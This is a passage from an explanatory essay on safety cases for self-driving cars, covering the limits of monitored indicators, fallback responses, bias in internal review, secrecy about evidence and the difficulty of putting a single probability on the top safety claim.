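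The count covers only what the car can observe. It can observe a driver's response time only when the driver has to respond, and if it fails to detect a vehicle, it will not record the error. Engineers would need an independent check for these cases, such as reviewing a random sample of recordings by hand.

The company also has to decide in advance what to do when an indicator crosses its limit. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) suggests responding to a serious risk detected on the road with a fallback or restricted operation, and reviewing how it affects the safety case. For merging, the company could stop using one ramp while engineers find out why drivers there respond more slowly.

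### Bias, secrecy and missing numbers

Confirmation bias is a danger because people who set out to argue that a system is safe may overlook evidence that it is not. Waymo has a separate team write the safety case and another internal reviewer check it for bias. Favarò and colleagues say this separation helps to uncover defeaters, but everyone they describe works inside the company and may feel the same pressure to launch. The hidden verification plan used by Imrie and colleagues is a stronger safeguard because the developers can't tune the policy to pass it. However, it works only if the company accepts a bad result.

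Outsiders also see little of the evidence. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that a developer need not reveal any technical information from its safety case to the public. The assessment report gives the degree of conformity with the standard, not the contents of the case. Favarò and colleagues leave out their targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Waymo says it has shared more detail about its safety processes than any other company. This detail is useful to other developers, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether Waymo's limit on stops near fast roads is strict or lenient. Companies could publish their assumptions and indicator rates without revealing their software.

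The third criticism is that a safety case rarely states how likely its top claim is to be true. If each of the seven sub-claims in the merge example has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true is only about 70%. Favarò and colleagues reply that such different risks cannot currently be combined into one number. A single figure could also look more precise than the judgements behind it.

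A company can still quantify parts of the argument, as the pedestrian example shows, and should do so wherever it can count failures. The chance that the model omits something important is much harder to quantify. For example, a company could measure the response times of a million mainline drivers and still not discover that its merge policy cannot recognise traffic cones.
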